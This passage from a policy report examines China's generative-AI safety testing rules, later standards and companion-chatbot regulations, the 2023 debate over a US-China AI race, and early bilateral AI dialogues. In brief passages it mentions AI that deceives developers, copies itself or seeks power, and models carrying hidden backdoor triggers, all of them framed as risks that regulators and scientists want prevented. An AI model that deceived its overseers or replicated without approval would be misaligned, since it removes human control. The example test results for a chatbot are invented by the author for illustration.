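Companies and ministries won concessions on accuracy, data, deadlines and fines, but none on political content. The final text kept the ban on output that incites subversion or separatism and, according to Sun and Zeng, extended it to users as well as providers. Article 3 calls for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, but the tolerance covers only technical flaws. If Chinese engineers consider a safety requirement unworkable, foreign negotiators should expect it to be softened between announcement and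 enforcement. An agreement reached with the CAC alone would also leave out the ministries that helped soften the rules last time.

### One chatbot through the process

A general chatbot open to the public could influence opinion on a large scale, so Article 17 requires the company offering it to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing before launch. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), released on 29 February 2024, explains how to carry out the assessment. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, Zhipu and Baichuan were among the organisations that drafted it, so they helped write the requirements for their own services.

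If the start-up has not trained its own model, it must build on one already filed with the regulator. As written, this rule excludes foreign open models that nobody has filed, which was awkward for the many Chinese developers who had relied on Meta's Llama.

The start-up then has to check its training data against a list of 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial offences, such as infringing copyright and disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of personal rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly in sensitive uses such as medicine.

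The company must sample every data source before collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" (which mostly means that it shows one of the first 29 risks), the company may not collect any of it, including the harmless material. If the source passes, the company must sample the material again after collecting it and filter out what bad content it can. It also needs a licence, contract or collection record for the data, which brings back in detail much of what the Interim Measures had dropped from the draft. Staff must read at least 4,000 random items from the finished collection, of which no more than 4 per cent may be bad. Software checks at least a tenth of the collection and may flag no more than 2 per cent.

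Next, the company builds its tests. It needs a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly, and three banks of questions:

- at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad content, covering all 31 risks
- at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer
- at least 500 questions that it should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health

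The main test uses the 2,000-question bank. The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random and checks whether the answers contain any of the 31 risks. It does this three times, once with human reviewers, once with keywords and once with a classification model (a program trained to sort text into categories). Each time, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of these risks. The company then draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. Invented results for the Hangzhou chatbot illustrate the thresholds.

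| Test | Sample | Needed to pass | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, human reviewers | 1,000 | at least 900 | 916 | pass |
| Clean answers, keywords | 1,000 | at least 900 | 948 | pass |
| Clean answers, classification model | 1,000 | at least 900 | 887 | fail |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | at least 285 | 288 | pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | no more than 15 | 21 | fail |

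The start-up cannot fix both failures in the same way. In the main test, TC260-003 accepts any answer that contains none of the 31 risks, not only the "correct" answers Sheehan describes. A polite refusal would normally pass, so a developer could score 100 per cent with a chatbot that refused everything. The last test prevents this by requiring the chatbot to discuss Chinese history and politics, where a wrong answer is dangerous to the company. If the start-up trains its model to refuse less, the model will probably produce more answers that the classification model flags.

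The 90 per cent threshold is also an average over all 31 risks. A risk with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 makes up 2.5 per cent of it, so a model could fail all 50 and still pass comfortably. That may be tolerable for age discrimination, but it would be a poor way to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, where a few successful answers could be disastrous. TC260-003 tells providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and to watch for AI that helps with malware or with biological or chemical weapons, but it includes no questions or thresholds for any of these risks.

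Three responsible managers must sign the assessment report (one person can hold two of the roles). If the chatbot misses some requirements, the company reports that the chatbot "partially" meets them and explains how it will fix the gaps. TC260-003 does not make a partial result an automatic failure, so the regulator decides. Chinese officials call the next step a filing, but in practice companies wait for permission, and Sheehan reports that some waited several months.

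After launch, the company must keep staff to monitor the service, repeat its assessment after major updates and let users withdraw their conversations from training data within about four clicks. It must also act against users who enter illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day, for instance by suspending their access.

### The 2025 national standard

In 2025 the Chinese authorities turned TC260-003, a technical document, into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, issued on 25 April and in force from 1 November. The prefix "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, while mandatory standards carry "GB" alone. The new standard keeps the same 31 risks and, in its main text, the 90 per cent pass rate. It moves the question banks, the keyword library and the refusal rates of 95 and 5 per cent to an appendix "for reference", which gives them less formal weight.

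The same appendix is much more detailed than the old document. For each requirement, it lists the records to read, the number of items to sample and the expected result, so an outside body could repeat a company's assessment. Test questions must now cover every language and medium that the service supports. Developers must also look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on a particular input. Models that run on a phone or other device need a built-in filter and safety logs, though China cannot enforce this on open-weight copies abroad.

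The national standard used in approving chatbots no longer requires providers to build on a filed model or to assess the security of their chip supply, although the CAC may still ask about either. It also drops its predecessor's paragraph about deception, self-copying and biological weapons. China has addressed those dangers in other documents since 2024, but the standard now gives them less attention.

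CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new versions quickly. Enforcement would fail first on the requirement to reassess a model after every important update, because a company that updates every few weeks has a strong reason to decide that an update was not important.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

A mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. It covers visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, according to *TC260 National AI Standards*, a guide by the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions. A hidden label helps a platform recognise a generated image after someone has cropped out the visible one, though a forger can strip the metadata too.

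The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) treats the new clause as part of a shift towards different rules for different sectors. Much of the clause promotes AI, with support for basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, according to the law firm Linklaters. The new penalties probably matter more to companies. Lusheng Law Firm puts the highest fine at 10 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum that the CAC dropped from its chatbot rules in 2023. The Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026) adds that the amendment extends the law's reach outside China.

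In March 2026 several agencies issued measures on ethical review. Organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health need a further review by experts. Latham & Watkins describe these duties as applying to AI activities, so they may cover research that the Interim Measures do not.

The most distinctive new rules concern AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, relative or lover. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) warned that the draft could impose heavy compliance burdens. Five agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction, but exempt customer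 service, work assistants and educational tools.

Companion services may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and a child under 14 needs a guardian's consent to use any other companion service. Providers may not set out to make users dependent or manipulate them into decisions that harm them. If a user threatens suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind users how long they have been talking, and it may not keep a conversation going when someone tries to leave. A provider must assess its service before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and app stores must check that it has done so. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, the same range that the CAC abandoned in 2023, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation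 endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

China still had no general AI law when these rules took effect. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model law in 2023, which Sun and Zeng thought a likely forerunner of the actual law. ComplianceHub, a compliance website, reports that AI legislation is on the State Council's agenda for 2026, though a bill may still be far off. Sheehan attributes the delay partly to a preference for narrow regulations that officials can issue quickly and revise, an approach they describe as *xiao, kuai, ling* ("small, fast, flexible"). If the leadership wanted a rule on dangerous capabilities, it could issue one in the same way, without waiting for a general law.

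### Are the rules only censorship?

Sheehan thinks the main purpose of the Interim Measures is to control political and other online content, and the academics Zou and Zhang also stress the measures' focus on information content. The testing rules support this reading. TC260-003 requires at least 200 keywords for each of the eight "core values" risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination, but sets no minimum for the other 14 risks. The bank of questions that a chatbot should refuse has to cover only the "core values" and discrimination risks.

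But the rules do more than protect the Party. The main question bank must include at least 450 questions on discrimination, 400 on the "core values" risks, and 280 on everything else. Companies can distribute the remaining 870 as they like, and probably use many of them for politics. Several of the "core values" risks, such as the promotion of terrorism, would worry a regulator in any country. The rules on copyright, personal data and children have little to do with protecting the Party.

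The companion rules are even better evidence, because they forced large companies to change popular products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or rebuilt companion features before the July deadline, according to *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank with no interest in flattering Beijing. FDD calls the approach consistent with China's history of censorship, but also thinks it reflects genuine concern about how these products can affect people, and wants the United States to treat them as a security risk too. Even so, Chinese regulators have added consumer protection without giving up any censorship. The companion rules also ban content that endangers national security or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past.

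### Did they slow Chinese companies?

In May 2026 Donald Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI testing a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. He signed a weaker version on 2 June, with voluntary tests of powerful models 30 days before release. Sheehan attacked the reasoning behind the delay in an article published the next day. He argues that China had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years, while its companies largely caught up with American ones.

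He attributes their catching up mostly to fundamentals, especially China's supply of AI researchers and the engineering resources of companies such as Alibaba. He does not claim that regulation helped. He thinks the rules did limited damage because they were narrow, because companies and researchers helped write the technical details, and because officials learned on the job. Regulators had only a crude grasp of the technology when they first met companies about their algorithms in 2022. Years of reviewing test results have since made enforcement faster and more reasonable.

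The rules may have slowed Chinese AI development. Sheehan himself reports that the tests delayed the first launches by months, and that some companies looked at the requirements and left generative AI for industrial applications. Nobody knows what those companies would have built. The success of the companies that went on to compete with American developers doesn't show how the rules affected the rest, and even the successful ones might have caught up sooner without regulation.

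Human reviewers have to check at least 5,600 items: 4,000 training items, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions. At five minutes each (a guess, and probably a generous one), that takes about 470 hours, or little more than a week for a team of ten. Writing thousands of test questions and cleaning the data take longer, and both are harder for a small company than for Alibaba. But the checking takes too little time to explain delays of several months. Most of the damage in 2023 more likely came from waiting for officials who were still working out how to judge the results, and those waits should have shortened as the officials gained experience.

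China's record shows that a country can regulate AI without falling behind. It is weaker evidence about the rules that people worried about severe risks tend to propose. The Interim Measures apply to services that companies offer to the public and exempt private research and training. A rule that made a developer stop training a dangerous model would restrict that exempted work, so the experience of Chinese companies since 2023 provides very little evidence of how much such a rule would slow a country's AI development.

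## The 2023 debate over whether China would race

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the US government might license the most powerful AI models. Senator Peter Welch, who wanted a new agency to regulate AI, asked what risks such an agency would pose. Altman answered that it could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress" (Hendrix, 2023, rush transcript). In context, Altman was describing a risk of an agency he supported, but other people used the same claim to argue against any regulation.

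The claim predates ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". In the month Altman testified, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells to the Pentagon, called the American position "relatively precarious" and said the United States had to move fastest.

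At the hearing, senators cited China mainly to argue against pausing the development of more powerful AI, not against regulating it. In March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter asking developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and wanted safeguards, objected that "adversaries" were moving ahead and the world would not wait. Cory Booker, who also favoured regulation, said "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race." The psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus had signed the letter but thought a pause was unrealistic. He proposed leaving research unrestricted, to keep pace with foreign rivals, but requiring an outside review before a company released a product to 100 million people.

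### What the argument depended on

The claim that regulation would give China the lead depends on four premises: that American rules would slow American developers, that China was close enough to overtake them, that China would not restrain itself, and that a Chinese lead would do more harm than the rules prevented. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published in Foreign Affairs, disputed the first three and called the fear "overblown". Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding had just published the study of 26 Chinese models.

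Some rules, such as a duty to publish test results, take little time to follow, while a licensing requirement could delay a developer by a year. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay from the same months, adds that regulation can redirect innovation. Its examples include car safety requirements, which led to airbags and antilock brakes, and a 1974 law that limited what credit card holders owed after a fraud. Card networks then had to bear the losses, so they began using neural networks to detect suspicious purchases, one of the technology's first commercial uses. These cases show that an industry can benefit from rules, but neither industry was worried about a foreign rival at the time. A more relevant example comes from Altman's testimony. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it, and was still ahead of everyone when it released the model.

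Toner, Xiao and Ding reported that Chinese researchers put their own models at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Ding gave a lower figure in an interview that June, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, saying that Chinese laboratories had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on tests. If the lead was two years, a rule that delayed American companies by six months would have cut it to 18 months, and Chinese developers would have taken the lead only if American rules delayed those companies by more than two years in total.

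Toner and her co-authors also doubted that China could keep up its pace alone. Chinese teams relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad, so a slowdown there would slow them too. Ding told his interviewer that he had seen nothing among the 26 models like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of improving a model with human feedback on its answers. He blamed this partly on revenue targets at the big Chinese companies, which left their researchers less freedom to experiment. But this part of the reply depended on a lead that might not last, since a follower can stay close and learn to lead. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time", according to Fortune (2025), and asked for regulation that "does not slow us down".

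Schmidt was wrong to describe China as unregulated. By 2023, its rules on synthetic media required providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and the CAC's April draft was stricter. Navigating AI Risks notes that Xi's 2021 campaign against the technology industry had cut the companies' market value by about $1 trillion. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

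The reply relied too heavily on the April draft, though. The CAC dropped or softened its most onerous demands within three months, as Ding had predicted in his interview, and it is still uncertain how much the remaining rules slowed Chinese companies. Toner, Xiao and Ding also argued that regulation was a serious impediment in China but need not be one in America, which assumes that Congress would write better rules than the CAC. And because the Chinese rules were mainly about content, they were good evidence that Beijing would accept commercial costs for political control, but much weaker evidence that it would accept them to prevent a dangerous system.

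It is harder to argue from evidence about how much harm a Chinese lead would do. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay that Transformer quotes, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Toner, Xiao and Ding did not claim that Chinese leadership would be harmless. They recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on estimates of Soviet strength that turned out to be fictional, and warned that the harms of unregulated AI would keep multiplying in the meantime. Someone who shared Andreessen's fear could accept every fact in their article and still think the risk too great.

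### The case against Chinese restraint

Sceptics had stronger evidence than Schmidt's remark. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a major centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Beijing backed it with large sums of public money. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, concluded in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI.

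The plan was real policy, but its aim was to develop an industry. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Fynn Heide notes that the plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general AI. A government can want AI in every factory without racing to build a machine that outperforms people at everything. Americans often treated the two goals as the same. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

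Military use was the better argument that China would race. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country fastest to bring new technology into warfare would win. His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, so he had a financial interest in the question. (Transformer, which stresses such interests, discloses that its main funder has long supported work on catastrophic AI risks.) Corvino and Li (2024), who had no contract to win, report in *Survey* that China was building AI into its air defences and using language models in "cognitive domain operations", which try to influence how people abroad think. The Interim Measures govern services offered to the public and do not cover these military uses. China could therefore have regulated chatbots strictly while racing in secret in its military laboratories,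 and American officials and Chinese safety researchers might not have known.

Williams (2025) later made the sceptical case in The Washington Quarterly. He cites Xi's description of the contest as the "front line and main battlefield of international competition" and argues that the stakes "will not permit either nation to relent". If he is right, reassurance would be pointless, because each side would race regardless of what it believed about the other.

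### Two games

Game theory makes this disagreement precise. Suppose each country can either race or be careful, accepting delays for the sake of safety. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented to illustrate two kinds of preference. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China is careful | China races |
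|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China is careful, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same holds for China, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Talk cannot help here, because even an American president who was certain that China would be careful would do better by racing.

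An assurance game has one important difference. Each side now prefers joint care to racing alone.

| Assurance game | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The best choice now depends on what each side expects. Let *p* be the probability, in American eyes, that China will be careful. Then:

- the expected value of care is 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
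- the expected value of racing is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Care is better than racing when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* is above 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, racing scores 1.6 and care 1.2, while at 70 per cent, care scores 2.8 and racing 2.4. In this game, a dialogue that raised each side's confidence from 30 to 70 per cent would lead both to switch from racing to care, without a treaty or a penalty.

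A country might have these preferences because it fears the technology as well as its rival. A country that races alone gains an advantage but runs a greater risk of losing control of what it builds, and a government that takes this risk seriously will value winning less. So it mattered in 2023 whether influential people in China believed the risks were severe, because such beliefs could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

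Promises are still not believable in the assurance game. A country that intends to race gets 3 if its rival is careful and only 1 if its rival races too, so it would promise to be careful even while planning to race. To raise *p*, a promise has to come with something a racer would not do or could not fake, such as an expensive delay or an inspection.

Fear of losing also raises the threshold for choosing care. If being left behind is worth −4 instead of 0, the expected value of care falls to 8*p* − 4, and care is better only when *p* is above five-sixths (about 83 per cent). Andreessen's view of Chinese dominance would therefore make a race more likely, even between two countries that would both rather avoid one.

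Governments play the game more than once, so they may cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that races alone gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in every later round if the other side responds by racing too. The threat of retaliation works only if each side can see what the other has done, and a training run is easier to hide than a missile test.

### What Chinese developers wrote and did

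Ding and Xiao found that 12 of the papers and announcements for the 26 models they studied discussed ethics or governance. They had set out partly to test a common Western belief that Chinese AI laboratories ignored ethics. Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI, had written in 2021 that papers from Chinese organisations typically did not discuss bias or ethics. In one of the 12, Inspur's team showed that Yuan 1.0 could be steered into giving discriminatory answers, and printed one in which the model tied women's social status to their fertility. Two other teams warned that language models could produce fake news. Alibaba's M6-10T team had tried to remove hate speech, terrorism and pornography from its training data, but admitted that some would remain. It recommended restricting access to models trained on data outside the common public collections.

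Energy use was the third main topic. The papers on Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and M6-10T all discussed ways to reduce computation and emissions, but a company short of chips has reason to save computation anyway. None of the three topics is a severe risk. Ding said in his interview that discussion of AGI and long-term safety was "not as robust and deep" in China as in Western countries, and he thought that Chinese concern about bias had largely spread from Western organisations. Ding and Xiao warned against taking the rhetoric of publications at face value, and the 12 papers are evidence of beliefs about ordinary harms.

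One exception was Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University, who leads one of China's top AI teams. He argued in a China Computer Federation publication that researchers should not even touch "strong AI", a near equivalent of AGI. This was only one professor's opinion, but it was more restrictive than the position of most Western safety researchers, and he published it for his own profession rather than for foreigners.

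Ding and Xiao also had a little evidence of how Chinese developers behaved. In January 2023 they applied to use the four Chinese models or platforms that were then open to the public. Applicants had to describe their background and intended use for Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and for GLM-130B (from BAAI and its partners), but not for BAAI's WuDao platform or Baidu's Wenxin platform. All four had user agreements that banned harmful content and disclaimed responsibility for what the model produced.

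A developer that screens users loses some customers, so screening is stronger evidence of concern about misuse than a paragraph in a paper. But two out of four is a tiny sample, and Ding and Xiao only inferred that fear of misuse was the reason. GLM-130B was also open-weight, so its developers had little control after approving someone. BAAI screened users of one system but not another. The expert who spoke of an arms race was from BAAI, which also held the 2023 conference day on frontier safety. Its staff evidently held both attitudes, so an American who quoted only one of them could have made BAAI look either eager to race or concerned about safety.

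### Signatures and surveys

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included senior figures from China's AI community, among them Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had also signed the call for a pause. In July Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. MIRI quotes him as adding that people had not given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind".

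These signatures show that some prominent Chinese scientists believed AI posed severe risks. They did not commit any laboratory to anything, and the signatories did not speak for the government. The statement may still have had an effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits it, together with Chinese participation in Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, with making AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy, though a lower priority than economic growth.

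Zeng also asked other people in China what they thought of the pause. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports an anonymous online questionnaire that 566 people had completed by 4 April. A pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4 was supported by 27.39 per cent, and another 5.65 per cent wanted to pause all research on large models for six months. A further 30.57 per cent opposed a pause, and 29.51 per cent thought it would not work. The report does not account for the remaining 7 per cent or so. 90.81 per cent agreed that an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services.

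The people who worked on large models were less keen on a pause. In the report, 45.71 per cent of them opposed one and 81.43 per cent favoured the mandatory framework. Those percentages fit a group of 70 people, with 32 against the pause and 57 for the framework. Even a proper random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and Zeng's team does not explain how it found its respondents. The near-unanimous support for a framework is also easy to overrate, because the question did not mention what a framework would require or cost.

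Nick Corvino and Boshen Li asked the pause question again a year later, in April 2024, in a survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent a small sum. Their article also gives American polls for comparison.

| Survey | Respondents | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng's team, 2023 | 566 people in China | 33% | 31% |
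| Corvino and Li, 2024 | 1,028 elite students in Beijing | 35% | 43% |
| YouGov, 2023 | US public | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | 51% | 25% |

The Chinese and American figures are not strictly comparable, because the questions differed and only Zeng's team reported a separate share who thought that a pause would not work. But both Chinese groups were clearly less attracted to a pause than Americans were. Only 17 per cent of the students worried that AI might threaten the human race, though 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI and 61 per cent rejected the idea that it would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Corvino and Li caution that the answers on regulation and cooperation match the government's position, and that respondents had supplied their WeChat identities to get paid. Taken at face value, the students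 wanted rules and cooperation without being especially frightened of AI. This gives little support for assuming the preferences in an assurance game, which depend on a government fearing what it might build.

### What the leadership said

The Politburo mentioned general AI in a published statement for the first time on 28 April 2023. In a single sentence, it called for attention to developing general AI and preventing risks, and for an innovation ecosystem. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". Heide cites a definition in the state-run Economic Daily that is closer to AGI because it includes autonomy and creativity.

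Journalists read the Politburo's sentence on AGI in opposite ways. Jiang and Feng, of the South China Morning Post, reported that the leaders had "gone public with their concerns" about AGI, while the state-run Global Times (2023) treated the meeting as another push for technological self-reliance. The surrounding text supports the Global Times reading, since the translation in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* shows the sentence straight after passages on self-reliance, electric vehicles and charging stations. A week later, Xi urged the country to seize the opportunities of AI for its industry (Pan, *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*). The Politburo statement was policy, since lower officials take their direction from such texts, but it called for both growth and risk prevention without explaining what officials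 should do when the two conflicted.

The Beijing city government gave an early answer within weeks, when it issued two documents on general AI whose contents Heide groups under four priorities: more computing power, more training data, better algorithms, and safety and oversight. The city called computing power an "urgent" need and planned to pool and subsidise resources for large-model developers. On safety, it wanted independent non-profit bodies to develop tests for models, and it repeated the national demand for security assessments of systems that could influence the public. It also encouraged research on "intent alignment", or getting a model to do what people actually want. The phrase comes from technical AI safety work at Western laboratories, which someone in the city government had evidently been following. But most of the programme was about building stronger models faster, and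 Heide thought it unclear whether strong oversight would follow.

On 30 May, the day of the extinction statement, Xi chaired a national security meeting that called for better governance of AI. A news story carried by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group, presented the two events side by side, which made them look like responses to the same concern. Heide translates the meeting's aim as a higher level of "AI safety governance", while the Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) uses "security governance" and reports that the meeting also stressed "political security". The Chinese word is again *anquan*, and alongside "political security" it probably meant protecting the Party's rule at least as much as preventing accidents. The meeting is good evidence that the leadership regarded AI as dangerous, but not that it feared the same dangers as the scientists who signed the statement.

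In October 2023 Concordia AI, a safety consultancy based in Beijing, published *State of AI Safety in China*. Corvino and Li cite it when they describe China's position on addressing AI's risks as the least clear of any major player's. The government's conduct, as shown by its spending, suggested that it favoured speed. Corvino and Li wrote in August 2024 that Beijing had given leading laboratories resources to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but had made no major investment in safety research, for instance through grants from its national science foundation. An American official judging in 2023 whether China was more than 50 per cent likely to be careful would have had a good deal of opinion, some ambiguous policy and very little conduct to go on. The two governments also held no talks devoted to AI until 2024, so the official could not have asked a Chinese counterpart in such talks.

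## The first official talks, November 2023 to January 2025

The American and Chinese governments held no talks devoted to AI before 2024, but some scholars and former officials from the two countries did. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) opened a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Its members agreed that humans, not AI, should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed that principle in November 2024, and it was the only specific commitment on AI that the two governments made to each other during Biden's presidency.

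### The unofficial dialogues

Brookings proposed the project at a conference in July 2019 to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who headed the Tsinghua centre. Chris Meserole, one of the project's American founders, explained the reasoning in Brookings' webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). He had feared a military AI arms race between the two countries, with no channel for correcting misunderstandings. The two teams met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic, and had held 11 rounds of talks by January 2025.

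Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written shortly before the official talks began, says the teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that humans should keep appropriate oversight of such weapons and control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Only the nuclear point reached an official US-China text. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, told the webinar that the group was proud of this. The dialogue came before the official text, so it plausibly had some influence, but the United States had already adopted a similar rule for its own forces in 2022. The dialogue may have done more to show American officials that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the principle.

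The teams also published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. For the first six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", they compared each government's published definitions without trying to merge them. China Daily reported that Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who worked on the glossary, said at the January 2025 webinar that the aim was partly to understand why the two sides' definitions differed. No official US-China text adopted the glossary, but a negotiator could use it to check whether both sides meant the same thing by a term.

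Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere held separate talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, with their governments' knowledge, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation focused mainly on the Middle East and North Africa, arranged the meetings. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so the companies behind China's most widely used AI products were absent. One participant said that later meetings would discuss technical proposals for aligning AI systems with each society's laws and culture, but there is no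 known agreed text.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety dealt most directly with severe risks. Participants included the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In Beijing in March 2024, they signed a set of red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its ability to do these things. The red lines were far more specific than anything the two governments published together in 2024, and no US-China text adopted them. This may be because they would have required both governments to restrain their developers, while accepting the nuclear principle did not require either government to change what its companies did.

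### Three events in four weeks

Official diplomacy sped up in October 2023. The table shows the highest of the four feasibility levels that each step reached. None of the steps produced a working channel or a restraint that the other side could verify.

| Date | Step | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative | None, because China acted alone |
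| 1–2 November 2023 | Both countries attend the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England | Agreed text, shared with 26 other countries and the European Union |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California | Meeting, with a promise of further talks |
| 21 March and 1 July 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts an American and then a Chinese resolution on AI | Agreed texts, non-binding and shared with the whole UN |
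| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Meeting |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima, Peru | Agreed text between the two countries |

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. It called for AI to remain under human control and for testing based on a system's level of risk, which an American official could have endorsed. But it also asserted every country's equal right to develop AI, opposed "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures", and called for the United Nations to play a central role. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before. The initiative required very little of China and helped it seek support from developing countries, so it was weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits. It was a good preview of the position Chinese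 diplomats took to Geneva seven months later.

Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation to Bletchley because she believed Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak argued that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, and signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Neither government used language this strong about advanced AI in its later accounts of their bilateral talks.

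On the second day of the summit, however, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after their release. China had signed a general text about severe risks but was not part of this agreement, though practical work on testing was closer to what a useful safety dialogue would have to do.

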